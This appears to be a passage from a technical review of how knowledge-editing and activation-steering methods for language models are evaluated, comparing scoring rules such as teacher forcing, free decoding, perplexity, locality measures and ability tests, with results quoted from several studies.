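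Scores on the three metrics can differ widely. Jung, Son and Lim (2026), in *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization*, applied a stream of edits to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and let the model answer freely. Their method, GLIME, scored highest of the seven methods tested on all three metrics, with 83.0 per cent on the original prompts, 80.0 per cent on paraphrases and 18.4 per cent on questions that needed several steps of reasoning. Some of the drop on multi-step questions may come from the model's general weakness at them.

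### Likelier than the old answer, or actually written

Under the probability criterion, an edit succeeds if the model finds the new answer $y^*$ likelier than the old answer $y$:

$$P(y^* \mid x) > P(y \mid x)$$

Under the generation criterion, the model has to write the new answer. Suppose that after the edit, the new answer, "Paris", has a probability of 0.02, the old answer, "Seattle", has 0.01, and "the" has 0.60. The edit passes the probability test because "Paris" is more likely than "Seattle", but the model will most likely write something like "the future".

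In *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2025) compared the two criteria after making 1,000 edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Their generation rule required the new answer to appear within 50 tokens and the old one not to appear at all. The data came from CounterFact, a set of deliberately false statements, and zsRE, a set of questions and answers. MEND uses a separately trained network to compute the change in the weights, and EMMET is related to ROME and MEMIT.

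| Method and data | Probability criterion | Generation criterion |
|---|---|---|
| MEND, CounterFact | 51.5% | 1.8% |
| IKE, CounterFact | 68.8% | 0.4% |
| EMMET, zsRE | 57.7% | 0.1% |

MEND's score of 51.5 per cent is close to chance, since a model with no systematic preference between the two answers would score 50 per cent. MEND also scored 49.3 per cent on paraphrases and 50.1 per cent on facts that should have stayed the same. By the generation criterion, the model got only 1.3 per cent of those unrelated facts right, down from 48.1 per cent before editing. The most likely explanation is that 1,000 edits had broken the model. IKE is a different case, because its model still got 37.7 per cent of the unrelated facts right in generated text.

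The strict rule also misclassifies some outputs. After an edit that changed Guillaume Durand's position from bishop to pope, the model wrote "pope" and then called him the bishop of Rome. The rule counts this as a failure because the word "bishop" appears, although every pope is the bishop of Rome. Another edit changed Jalil Lespert's mother tongue from French to Dutch. The model wrote "Dutch" and added that he had a good understanding of French, which doesn't contradict the edit. Park and colleagues list both as examples of a model reverting to the old fact. A clearer example is an edited model that first said people in Colombia understand English and then gave Spanish as the official language. String matching takes little effort, but someone should read a sample of the outputs it marks as failures before trusting the rate.

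### Teacher forcing

Many editing papers use neither criterion. They score an answer token by token, using a procedure called teacher forcing, which works like this:

1. Append the correct answer to the question, as in "Who got the first Nobel Prize in physics? Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen".
2. Run the model once over the whole text. At every position it predicts the next token, so a single run gives a prediction for each token of the answer.
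3. Compare each prediction with the correct token and report the share that match.

For an answer $y$ of $T$ tokens, the score is

$$\text{match}(x,y) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf{1}\left[y_t = \arg\max_{v} P(v \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the correct tokens before position $t$. The model's own earlier predictions do not matter, as *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) points out. In free decoding (also called autoregressive decoding), by contrast, each token the model picks becomes part of the input for the next.

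Suppose each part of the name "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" is one token and the model, generating freely, would answer "Albert Einstein". Under teacher forcing, its first prediction, "Albert", is wrong. It is then given "Wilhelm" before predicting the second token and "Wilhelm Conrad" before predicting the third, which makes "Röntgen" easy to guess. If it gets both right, it scores two thirds, even though its own answer would have been completely wrong.

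Average token accuracy under teacher forcing, where the model is given the correct prefix, can exceed the share of answers the model gets completely right. If a model predicts each token of a three-token answer with 90 per cent accuracy, it scores 0.90 under teacher forcing. In free decoding, it gets the whole answer right about 73 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729) if the errors are independent. If they are not, the figure could lie anywhere from 70 per cent, when no answer contains more than one error, to 90 per cent, when all the errors fall in the same answers. For a ten-token answer with independent errors, it would be about 35 per cent.

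Researchers who have only teacher-forced predictions can count the answers with no errors instead of averaging accuracy over tokens. If the model always picks its most likely token, it writes the complete answer exactly when all its teacher-forced predictions are correct, because its own text matches the supplied text until its first mistake. This count doesn't show what the model would write after the answer.

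Teacher forcing also raises the baseline score. Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, found that an unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 45.7 per cent on zsRE questions with teacher forcing and 18.1 per cent without it.

### From 96 per cent to 39 per cent

*The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough study of how scoring inflates editing results. Its benchmark, QAEdit, has 19,249 questions from the existing collections Natural Questions (real Google queries), TriviaQA and SimpleQA. GPT-4 identified the subject of each question, which some editing methods need, and wrote a paraphrase of the question. The edits teach the model true answers, and the researchers tested each model only on questions it had got wrong before editing, between 10,213 and 12,715 per model. This removes the baseline problem, because hardly any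 success can come from what the model already knew.

They evaluated each edit separately, starting from the original model each time, and scored the results in two ways. The conventional evaluation used the bare question, teacher forcing, an output cut to the length of the correct answer, and the share of matching tokens. The realistic evaluation added a short task instruction before the question and let the model write freely until it reached a natural stopping point. GPT-4o mini then judged whether the answer was correct. These are the reliability scores for Llama-2-7b-chat on QAEdit:

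| Method | How it edits | Conventional | Realistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | Fine-tunes one layer on the new answer | 100.0% | 61.1% |
| ROME | Rewrites one weight matrix | 95.5% | 58.5% |
| MEMIT | Changes several layers | 92.9% | 55.2% |
| MEND | Computes the change with a trained network | 94.2% | 33.3% |
| WISE | Adds a second memory and routes questions to it | 99.8% | 21.6% |
| GRACE | Stores corrections and leaves the weights alone | 98.3% | 1.2% |

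The realistic scores averaged 38.5 per cent. Across all three models in the study (the others were Mistral-7b and Llama-3-8b), the average was 38.9 per cent, compared with 95.6 per cent under the conventional evaluation. The new questions explain little of the gap, because scores on the older benchmarks also fell, from 95.6 to 43.8 per cent on zsRE and from 96.5 to 55.7 per cent on CounterFact. The conventional scores also obscured the differences between methods, since all six looked nearly perfect and GRACE looked better than ROME.

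To find the causes, Yang, Sun and colleagues changed one part of the evaluation at a time, using 3,000 QAEdit questions and Llama-3-8b, on which MEND could not run. The scores fell as the evaluation became more realistic. The rows below put the results in sequence, and each row keeps the changes from the rows above it.

| Evaluation | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
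| Conventional | 100.0% | 98.5% | 96.5% | 99.8% | 90.8% |
| Instruction before the question | 93.7% | 93.0% | 90.7% | 41.2% | 83.8% |
| Free decoding | 80.0% | 85.1% | 78.6% | 3.6% | 59.2% |
| LLM judge instead of token matching | 75.1% | 78.3% | 70.4% | 0.3% | 48.2% |
| Natural stopping point | 52.8% | 55.6% | 52.9% | 0.0% | 10.8% |

For every method except GRACE, scores fell most when the output was no longer cut to the length of the correct answer. ROME lost 22.7 percentage points at this step, compared with 5.5 to 7.9 at each of the other steps. The cut had hidden whatever the model wrote after that point. One edited model gave Röntgen's name correctly and then repeated it over and over. Another, asked for the date on which April Fools' Day ends at noon, began with the correct "April 1st" but continued "ends at noon on April 2nd".

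GRACE failed earlier, when the instruction appeared. It had stored its corrections for the bare question and did not match the question in a slightly different setting. Its score fell from 41.2 to 3.6 per cent at the next step, which suggests that much of the 41.2 per cent came from the correct tokens supplied by teacher forcing.

The size of each fall depends partly on the order of the changes. When no instruction was given, letting the model stop naturally lowered FT-M's score from 100.0 to 20.2 per cent, a much larger fall than the one in the table. The instruction made it harder for most methods to produce the new answer but easier for the model to stop after giving it.

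The final scores combine whether the model states the fact and whether it stops properly, because the judge's instructions include an example in which a correct answer, repeated several times, counts as incorrect. Both matter to a user, but reporting them separately would help someone trying to improve an editing method, since they are different problems. Gu and colleagues raise a related concern that a judge may be biased when it compares texts of very different lengths. Answers in these datasets usually have fewer than five tokens, while the evaluation lets the model write up to 512. Neither concern makes the conventional scores reliable, because ROME had already fallen from 98.5 to 78.3 per cent and WISE from 90.8 to 48.2 per cent when the output was still cut to the right length.

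Yang, Sun and colleagues describe their results as proof that the problems exist, not as a survey of every method and model. They offer no new editing method. They did not test portability, and they left out methods that supply the new fact in the prompt, which might do better on questions like these.

### A thousand edits in a row

A model's maintainer will rarely need just one edit, so the same study applied 1,000 QAEdit edits one after another and tested all of them at the end. Average reliability under the realistic evaluation was 12.4 per cent for Llama-2-7b-chat, 8.9 for Mistral-7b and 6.5 for Llama-3-8b, or 9.3 per cent overall. Most of that came from FT-M, which averaged 40.5 per cent but badly degraded unrelated answers. The other five methods averaged about 3 per cent, and ROME and MEMIT never exceeded 0.2 per cent.

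A smaller experiment shows how the decline happens. The researchers used MEMIT to make 100 edits to Llama-3-8b in five batches of 20, and retested every earlier batch after each new one. The first batch scored well initially but deteriorated as more were added. Later batches were also less successful from the start. Testing each fact only immediately after editing it would detect the falling success of new edits but miss the loss of old ones.

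Results also depend on how many edits are made at once. On QAEdit, MEMIT did best when it made all the changes in a single batch, while FT-M did best with one edit at a time. After 1,000 edits to Llama-3-8b, both methods scored below 30 per cent at every batch size. Park and colleagues made 1,000 edits as a mass update and report much higher scores for MEMIT, with 90.9 per cent on CounterFact by their strict generation rule and 48.7 per cent on zsRE. They used the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3-8b and chose the edited layer for their own setup, so batching is not the only difference. A score after 1,000 edits is hard to interpret unless the paper also states whether the edits were made together or in sequence, and what kind of questions were used to test them.

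### When the answer changes but the choice does not

An edited model might write the new answer even though the edit replaced the old one only superficially. Gu and colleagues call this surface compliance. They define it as writing the new answer in free decoding but not picking it in a multiple-choice question that also offers the old answer.

One test starts by recording the unedited model's answer to a zsRE question. When asked who discovered the asteroid 14 Irene, the model answered "Aubert". Researchers then edit the model to give the correct answer, "John Russell Hind", and ask it to choose between the two names, in some versions with a third option of being uncertain. This puts the old answer in direct competition with the new one, whereas an open question lets the model complete a familiar pattern.

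The main experiment tested three recent editors on 1,000 facts in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. AlphaEdit restricts its changes to directions that should not affect stored knowledge, RLEdit uses reinforcement learning to train an editor, and UltraEdit needs no such training.

| Measure | Unedited | AlphaEdit | RLEdit | UltraEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token match with teacher forcing | 45.7% | 96.2% | 93.6% | 89.9% |
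| Exact match in free decoding | 18.1% | 78.0% | 72.5% | 58.5% |
| LLM judge | 34.0% | 84.4% | 58.9% | 56.6% |
| New answer chosen over the old | 33.7% | 79.4% | 41.9% | 37.3% |

AlphaEdit largely passed. RLEdit and UltraEdit changed what the model wrote but hardly changed what it chose. Elsewhere the paper reports that both scored below the unedited model, so the safest conclusion is that they made little difference to its choices. If all the figures cover the same questions, RLEdit produced surface compliance on at least 30.6 per cent of them, because the edited model wrote the correct answer on 72.5 per cent but chose it on only 41.9 per cent.

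Probabilities would not have revealed this. Gu and colleagues also measured the log-probability of the new answer minus that of the old one, and RLEdit's average margin was 8.17. If the logarithms are natural, the new answer was about 3,500 times as likely as the old one at that margin, yet the model chose the old answer or uncertainty more than half the time. UltraEdit in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct shows the opposite mismatch. It scored 74.2 per cent under teacher forcing, but its average margin was −7.28, so the old answers were still much more likely than the new ones.

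Another experiment tested whether an edit can be undone and made again. The researchers edited in the correct facts, replaced them with false ones, then restored the same correct facts. With AlphaEdit, the model chose the current target 79.4 per cent of the time after the first round, 56.6 per cent after the second and 56.8 per cent after the third. A test on a previously unedited model will therefore overestimate how well edits work for facts that need repeated updates, such as who holds an office.

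Gu and colleagues' claim that the multiple-choice test measures "genuine" memory is less certain. Steering can change a model's choice of letter without changing its free text, and there is no obvious reason to treat the choice as the truer sign of what a model knows. Printing the old answer in the question may also make the model more likely to choose it. The order of the options made only a small difference (40.7 against 38.4 per cent), but the researchers report this check only for the unedited model. The experiment does show that an edit can work in one form of question and fail in another about the same fact. The tests covered only one dataset and models of up to eight billion parameters, and they left out methods that keep new facts in a separate memory.

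Jung and colleagues found a similar split when they removed parts of their method, GLIME, which trains the model on each edit together with unrelated pairs of better and worse replies. The pairs are meant to preserve the model's normal behaviour. Without them, reliability barely changed, from 83.0 to 82.6 per cent, but the model's score at picking the new answer from four options fell from 63.3 to 1.4 per cent. Measuring only reliability would have missed this effect.

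*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examined more broadly how deeply facts can be implanted, including whether they carry over to related contexts and whether the model represents them internally as it does genuine knowledge. Prompting and methods that rewrite weights directly did not implant facts deeply. Fine-tuning on many synthetic documents consistent with the new fact often did, except when the fact contradicted basic knowledge about the world. This suggests that shallow edits are partly due to the method used, rather than an unavoidable result of changing a trained model.

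### Free decoding in newer work

By 2026, some papers had begun to report both kinds of score. Jung and colleagues applied their edits one at a time, tested the model after the last one and printed the teacher-forced and free-decoding results side by side. For the original prompts, the reliability scores of AlphaEdit and GLIME were:

| Model and data | AlphaEdit, teacher forcing | AlphaEdit, free decoding | GLIME, teacher forcing | GLIME, free decoding |
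|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MQuAKE | 91.2% | 60.4% | 93.7% | 83.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, zsRE | 88.2% | 53.8% | 91.5% | 67.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MQuAKE | 98.6% | 20.1% | 95.8% | 77.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, zsRE | 98.4% | 35.4% | 94.8% | 41.7% |

On Qwen2.5-7B, AlphaEdit scored higher than GLIME on both datasets under teacher forcing, but lower under free decoding. Teacher forcing can therefore rank editing methods incorrectly as well as inflate their scores.

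The best of these scores are well above the 9.3 per cent average in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, which suggests progress, though the data and scoring rules differ. Older methods still scored very low. With Llama-3.1-8B on MQuAKE, MEMIT scored 1.4 per cent in free decoding and a refined version of ROME scored 7.4 per cent. When Jung and colleagues extended the sequence to 5,000 edits, AlphaEdit's scores fell sharply after about 3,000, while GLIME's declined much less.

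The wording of the prompt still affects scores under free decoding. AlphaEdit on Qwen2.5-7B unexpectedly scored higher on paraphrases of the MQuAKE prompts (38.9 per cent) than on the originals (20.1 per cent). The originals were unfinished sentences and the paraphrases were questions, which an instruction-tuned model probably handles better. Free-decoding scores are also not comparable between papers. AlphaEdit scored 78.0 per cent on zsRE in Gu and colleagues' experiment and 53.8 per cent in Jung and colleagues', but the two experiments used slightly different Llama models and different sets of facts.

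The change in practice is also incomplete. *Merging Methods for Multilingual Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2026) still defines its success metrics, including portability, as average accuracy over the answer's tokens.

Newer methods that edit a whole passage into a model at once face a similar problem during the editing itself. *Improving Atomic-Fact Recall via Focused Views in Unstructured Knowledge Editing* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well edited models could recite a passage and answer separate questions about its facts. On one benchmark, Llama-3.1-8B edited with LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning, reproduced the passage perfectly by a measure of word overlap but gave the complete key phrase for only 43.8 per cent of the individual facts.

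Wu and colleagues trace part of this gap to teacher forcing, in which the model predicts each sentence of a passage during editing given the correct earlier sentences. This makes later facts easy to predict before the model has learned them. In Qwen2.5-7B, the loss (the average negative log-probability) was lower towards the end of the passages even before editing, and shuffling the sentences did not change the pattern. Editing then does less to teach the model those facts separately. When the researchers randomly disturbed the position information of the earlier text during editing, so that the model could rely less on that text, the share of complete key phrases in the LoRA example rose from 43.8 to 56.8 per cent. Recitation of the passage stayed at 99.9 per cent, so a test based on the passage alone would have shown no improvement.

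## Measuring damage to fluency, knowledge and other abilities

A steering vector or an edit can have its intended effect and still harm the rest of the model. Perplexity is the most common check. For a text $x$ of $T$ tokens,

$$\text{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right)$$

where $p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ is the probability the model gives to each token after reading the ones before it. The quantity inside the exponential is the average loss. If a model gave every token a probability of one quarter, its perplexity would be 4, as if it were choosing evenly among four tokens at each step.

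If an intervention changes the average loss from $L_0$ to $L_1$, perplexity changes by the factor

$$\frac{\text{PPL}_1}{\text{PPL}_0} = \exp(L_1 - L_0)$$

A rise in loss of 0.064 therefore raises perplexity by about 6.6 per cent, whatever the starting level. A fiftyfold increase in perplexity corresponds to a rise in loss of about 3.9.

A rise in average loss does not show which tokens became less likely. In a text of 1,000 tokens, a rise of 0.064 could mean that every token became about 6 per cent less likely, which hardly matters. It could also mean that ten tokens, perhaps the names and dates, became 600 times less likely while the others stayed the same.

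### Which text, and which model scores it

Papers often report perplexity without stating what text they used or which model scored it. When the changed model scores a fixed reference text, perplexity measures how well it still predicts ordinary writing. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) reports this for models edited with ROME, using Wikipedia articles from WikiText-2. Perplexity rose from 9.46 to 9.59 in LLaMA-3.2, from 7.43 to 8.07 in Qwen-2.5 and from 17.8 to 44.5 in GPT-2 XL.

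Only the factor by which perplexity changes can be compared across studies, because absolute perplexity depends on the test text. The unedited GPT-2 XL had a perplexity of 17.8 on WikiText-2 but 68.4 on the sentences that Yang, Sun and colleagues collected for *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (2024).

Perplexity on a reference text is a weak test of whether steering damages fluency. As in teacher forcing, the model predicts each token from the reference text instead of its own output, so its mistakes never build up. A steering vector that makes the model repeat itself after generating fifty tokens might barely change its perplexity on a Wikipedia article.

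The alternative is to score the text that the changed model writes. If the changed model also does the scoring, the result mostly reflects how confident it was in its own choices. Macocco and colleagues used an outside model, OLMo2-13B, because nobody knows in advance how an intervention will alter a model's probabilities. *Perturbation, Not Provenance* (Pletenev, 2026) used the original model with the steering removed. Either scorer will also penalise a style to which it assigns low probability, even if the intervention was meant to produce that style.

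### Why repetitive text scores well

Repeated text is easy to predict, so it lowers perplexity. Suppose a model writes ten ordinary tokens, each with a probability of 0.05, and then falls into a loop of 90 tokens, each with a probability of 0.98. The perplexity of the whole text is about 1.4, compared with 20 if all 100 tokens had been like the first ten.

Macocco and colleagues found the same thing in real outputs. A text that repeated "carrots are carrot" had a perplexity of 4.29, while a fluent sentence about a young rabbit scored 17.47. The question "What is the sound of the carrot?" scored 50.31, partly because a short text gives the scorer little context. Across 48 combinations of model and method, the rank correlation between perplexity and judged fluency was 0. The type-token ratio, the number of different words divided by the total number of words, had a correlation of 0.81 with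 fluency.

Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, prove a related result for transformers that copy strings of zeros and ones. If such a model copies some string with certainty however long the string becomes, there must be other strings that it copies wrongly while its log-perplexity on them approaches zero. Their experiments use a row of zeros and the same row with a 1 at the end. As the row grows, the model's predictions for the two become almost identical, so it gets the final 1 wrong, but averaging over the whole row makes the error's effect on log-perplexity small. The same pattern appeared, with more noise, in Google's Gemma 3 4B.

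A simple measure of repetition counts n-grams, or runs of $n$ consecutive words:

$$\text{rep}_n = 1 - \frac{\text{number of different } n\text{-grams}}{\text{total number of } n\text{-grams}}$$

"A carrot is a carrot is a carrot is a carrot" contains ten pairs of neighbouring words but only three different ones, so $\text{rep}_2$ is $1 - 3/10 = 0.7$. *Beyond Multiple Choice* (2025), a study of steered summaries, uses Distinct-2, the number of different pairs divided by the total, which would be 0.3 here. Long texts repeat more word pairs than short ones, so the steered and unsteered texts should have similar lengths.

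Pletenev's experiments show why a study needs both measures. They tested whether steering could serve as a watermark, a hidden signal that identifies text as machine-written, and used perplexity to exclude damaged text. Steering Qwen3-1.7B strongly towards formality raised perplexity by a factor of only 1.15, which would have counted as acceptable, yet one completion in ten had collapsed into a loop. Changing the scorer did not help, since the factor was 1.13 when measured with an independent model, Llama-3.1-8B. Pletenev then excluded any setting at which more than 5 per cent of completions were either empty or so repetitive that fewer than half of their four-word sequences were unique.

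Weaker steering towards formal or complex language lowered perplexity to between 0.72 and 0.90 times its original level, because the text became more generic. A fall in perplexity can therefore also be a side effect. Pletenev measures distortion as the absolute value of the log of the ratio between the new and original perplexity, which counts both rises and falls.

Some failures leave little or no text to score. Bhandari and Wade (2026), in *Steering Under Compression*, steered models towards longer or shorter reasoning. Strong steering towards longer reasoning produced text that ran to the 2,048-token limit, while strong steering towards shorter reasoning produced empty replies. They excluded these cases from the average length but reported how often they occurred. The average alone would have made the steering look better than it was.

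### Perplexity as an alarm for collapse

In early 2024, Yang and colleagues showed that a single ROME edit could make a model unusable. After an edit stating that Elon Musk had acquired Twitter, GPT-J wrote meaningless text and did little better than guessing on three ability tests. Running such tests after every edit would take too long, so they proposed measuring perplexity on a fixed set of sentences as a quick check for damage.

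To check the idea, they edited three models to produce versions of each at 23 levels of perplexity, from the original level to about 50,000. Versions with higher perplexity generally did worse on the ability tests, and the researchers set the threshold for collapse at a perplexity of 1,000. Single ROME edits from CounterFact pushed perplexity past this threshold in 77 cases for GPT-2 XL, 85 for GPT-J and 21 for Llama 2 7B. In the two GPT models, the subject of most of these edits was a single common word at the start of the prompt. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) reproduced the effect with an edit that placed China in Antarctica and raised perplexity fiftyfold.

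The older measures could miss a collapse. After one edit about the maker of a product called Motion, GPT-2 XL had a perplexity of 6,275 and scored 55 per cent on PIQA, a test of physical common sense on which guessing gives 50. Yet its locality score for that edit was perfect, and its score for varied text, based on n-gram entropy, was 612, close to the 643 of a healthy edited model. A repetition test does not detect varied nonsense, and a perplexity test can miss repetitive text. Collapsed models can produce either, and *Rebuilding ROME* (2024) describes one that repeated a single word.

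A threshold of 1,000 is also too high to catch gradual harm. After 107 consecutive ordinary MEMIT edits, Llama 2 7B's perplexity had risen from 37.3 to 99.8, still well below the threshold, but its accuracy on Natural Questions had fallen from 18.6 to 1.2 per cent. Its accuracy had also fallen from 36.9 to 28.3 per cent on part of MMLU, a set of four-option questions covering 57 academic and professional subjects, where guessing would score about 25 per cent. Yang and colleagues, however, presented perplexity as a way to detect drastic changes, not as a precise measure of ability.

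Later results make it hard to choose any threshold. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (Anand, 2026) compares the effects of 1,000 edits to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, made with several methods, with the effects of random changes to the weights.

| Change to the model | Perplexity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.80 | 62.75% |
| MEMIT | 11.49 | 60.50% |
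| Severe random noise | 25.97 | 37.25% |
| LoRA with cautious settings | 28.96 | 62.75% |
| AlphaEdit | 30.70 | 27.50% |

The last three models have similar perplexities, but their MMLU scores range from the undamaged level to near chance. AlphaEdit scored 27.5 per cent on MMLU, yet its edit success rate was still 100 per cent and its locality score looked normal. The same happened with two of the other four combinations of model and method that Anand tested.

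The cautious LoRA edits tripled perplexity without changing the MMLU score, and a change in confidence may be part of the reason. Veličković and colleagues analyse a model that chooses between two answers, is right with frequency $a$ and always gives its choice the probability $c$. Its log-perplexity is

$$-a\log c - (1-a)\log(1-c)$$

A model that is right 80 per cent of the time with a confidence of 0.80 has a perplexity of 1.65. One that is right 85 per cent of the time with a confidence of 0.99 has a perplexity of 2.01, because confident errors raise perplexity sharply. Ranking the two by perplexity, where lower is better, would therefore favour the less accurate model.

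Anand's main finding is that editing made the model's confidence a worse guide to whether it was right, which neither perplexity nor MMLU would reveal. In tests on 174 unedited facts, Anand gave the model a passage that either agreed with its remembered answer or gave another one, then measured which answer it favoured and by how much. The size of that preference served as the measure of confidence. If confidence is a good guide to whether the model is right, a system can decline to answer when confidence is low. After editing, the error rate on the most confident quarter of decisions rose from 21.7 to 34.2 per cent. Random noise of a similar size to the edits had almost no effect on how well confidence separated right decisions from wrong ones.

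In another test, the model answered questions using retrieved documents. Its accuracy fell from 59.2 per cent to 47.1 per cent after the cautious LoRA edits and to 45.4 per cent after MEMIT. Every question came with a correct, an outdated and a deliberately misleading document, so accuracy would probably fall less in ordinary use. In a second model, the effect varied threefold depending only on the order of the edits.

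### Three meanings of knowledge retention

"Knowledge retention" can refer to whether a model keeps facts unrelated to an edit, keeps earlier edits after later ones are made, or keeps its general knowledge while being steered. A method can do well on one of these and badly on another, so a retention score is hard to interpret unless the paper states which facts it covers.

Overall accuracy is a poor measure of any of them, because losses and gains cancel out. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly before an intervention. Afterwards it still gets 50 of those right, and it also gets ten others right that it had previously got wrong. Accuracy is 60 per cent both times, but the model has lost one sixth of its correct answers. A better measure counts only the questions it got right before:

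$$\text{retained} = \frac{\text{number right before and after}}{\text{number right before}}$$

Here the result is 83 per cent. On multiple-choice questions, some of the ten lost answers may have been lucky guesses. Repeating the test on the unmodified model with the options in a different order shows roughly how many answers would change anyway.

For earlier edits, the "before" score is measured immediately after each edit. If 80 of 100 edits took hold at first and 40 of those survived the later edits, retention is 50 per cent and the final success rate is 40 per cent. Both figures are necessary because a method with only ten successful edits out of 100, nine of which survived, would have 90 per cent retention but a final success rate of 9 per cent.

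Researchers usually test how steering affects general knowledge by running a question set with and without the steering vector. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) used MMLU and TriviaQA to test several models, behaviours and steering strengths. The largest changes in accuracy were typically below 5 per cent, even though the same vectors made the models easier to attack. Other studies have found much larger losses, especially when steering uses several internal features at once.

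### Problems with the usual locality scores

Locality scores test facts that an edit should have left alone. For the edit that moves the Space Needle to Paris, one common test asks about another Seattle landmark and checks that the old city is still more likely than the new one:

$$\text{locality} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[P_{\text{edited}}(y_i^{\text{old}} \mid q_i) > P_{\text{edited}}(y_i^{\text{new}} \mid q_i)\right]$$

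Another common test compares the edited model's answer with the one in the dataset, either requiring every token to match or reporting the share of matching tokens under teacher forcing. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* argues that all these scores are unsuitable because none of them compares the model's behaviour before and after the edit.

The researchers first tested an unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 2,000 of the zsRE questions that papers use to measure locality. A judge found that the model's answer agreed with the dataset's on only 33 per cent of them, so most of the test concerned facts that the model did not know and therefore could not lose. Even where the answers agreed, the model matched the dataset's exact wording only 0.5 per cent of the time. Because of teacher forcing, the model's token accuracy was almost as high on questions where the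 answers disagreed (37.6 per cent) as on those where they agreed (40.6 per cent).

They then varied how strongly MEMIT protects existing knowledge by changing $\lambda$, the weight of its penalty on changes to the layer's outputs for unrelated text. They made 2,000 CounterFact edits at each of several settings. A useful locality score should have fallen as they reduced $\lambda$.

| Penalty weight $\lambda$ | Old answer likelier than new | Exact answer | Same most likely token as before | KL divergence |
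|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 89.3% | 21.3% | 100% | 0 |
| 1,500,000 | 89.7% | 22.2% | 95.4% | 0.015 |
| 15,000 | 87.7% | 23.4% | 76.8% | 0.431 |
| 150 | 87.1% | 23.0% | 74.1% | 0.552 |

At the weakest setting, editing changed the model's most likely next token on about a quarter of the unrelated questions, but it lowered the score comparing old and new answers by only about two points and raised the exact-answer score. On zsRE, only 29.4 per cent of the most likely tokens stayed the same at the weakest setting, yet token accuracy rose from 38.5 per cent in the unedited model to 42.9 per cent.

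The last two columns are based on the proposed replacements. Both look at the probabilities for the first token after the question, with no reference answer. If $p$ and $p'$ are these probabilities before and after the edit, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

$$D_{\text{KL}} = \sum_{v} p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{p'(v)}$$

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. It is zero only if nothing has changed. The other replacement, top-$k$ overlap, is the share of the $k$ most likely tokens before the edit that are still among the $k$ most likely afterwards. With $k$ = 1, it gives the "same most likely token" column.

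For example, suppose an edit changes the probability of "Seattle" from 0.7 to 0.5 and that of "Paris" from 0.2 to 0.4, with 0.1 left for everything else. The edit fully passes the usual test because "Seattle" is still more likely than "Paris", and the most likely token is unchanged, but the KL divergence is about 0.10.

The new measures changed which methods looked better. On zsRE, AlphaEdit scored slightly higher than MEMIT on token accuracy (45.3 against 43.3 per cent), but it preserved the most likely token on only 32.6 per cent of questions, compared with 46.0 per cent for MEMIT. The rankings of ten editing methods on CounterFact and zsRE also agreed more closely under the new measures. The correlation between the rankings, which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones, was between 0.75 and 0.97 for the new measures, compared with 0.28 and −0.09 for the usual scores.

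This is strong evidence against the usual scores, but the replacement measures detect change rather than harm. If an edited model begins its answer with "Seattle" instead of "The", the most likely token has changed even though the fact has not. A model that improved on an unrelated question would also lose points. The measures use only the first token of the answer, so they would miss a later error. Using MEMIT's penalty as the standard also favours these measures somewhat, because the penalty limits change in general, whether or not it affects any fact. A sensible evaluation would report KL divergence to measure the amount of change, and would use free decoding to test whether the edited model retains facts the unedited model could state.

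### What an ability test covers

An ability test can fail to detect damage if the intervention barely acts during the test. Bhandari and Wade applied their vector only at the last token position, at each step of generation. MMLU usually scores a single prediction, the letter of the answer, so the vector acted just once, and accuracy stayed flat at every strength. When they applied the vector at all positions, accuracy fell from 80 to 36 per cent. They switched to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, because the vector acts on every token as the model writes out its reasoning.

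The same study shows why the baseline for a steered, compressed model should be the compressed model without steering. Compressing Mistral-7B to four bits per weight lowered its GSM8K accuracy from 54.5 to 36.5 per cent before any steering. Anyone who compared the steered, compressed model with the original would have attributed that loss to the steering vector.

Even a test that the intervention reaches covers only some abilities. Macocco and colleagues point out that MMLU tests recognition of facts, which has little to do with the style or persona that steering often targets. *FisherEdit* (2026) compares its own editing method with others on six tests. Two rival methods, AlphaEdit and RECT, noticeably reduced scores on HumanEval, which tests code writing, and on GPQA's science questions. Anand's cautious LoRA edits had no effect on the MMLU score but made the model worse at judging evidence.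 Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, found that steering settings chosen to protect certain benchmarks could still damage abilities those benchmarks don't measure.

Evaluators also cannot tell from the steering vector alone which tests to run. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured how steering each of 67 behaviours affected the others in three models. Side effects were widespread and often asymmetric. For example, steering towards one behaviour might increase a second, while steering towards the second reduced the first. The similarity between two steering vectors explained at most 23 per cent of the effects.

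A broader set of tests reduces the risk. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes an intervention that limits a model's activations along one direction, to keep the model from drifting from its usual assistant persona. The researchers tested instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence, using 171 to 1,400 problems for each. Their best setting reduced harmful responses by nearly 60 per cent with no overall loss of ability. However, they chose that setting by adding up the changes across the four tests, so a gain on one test could offset a loss on another.

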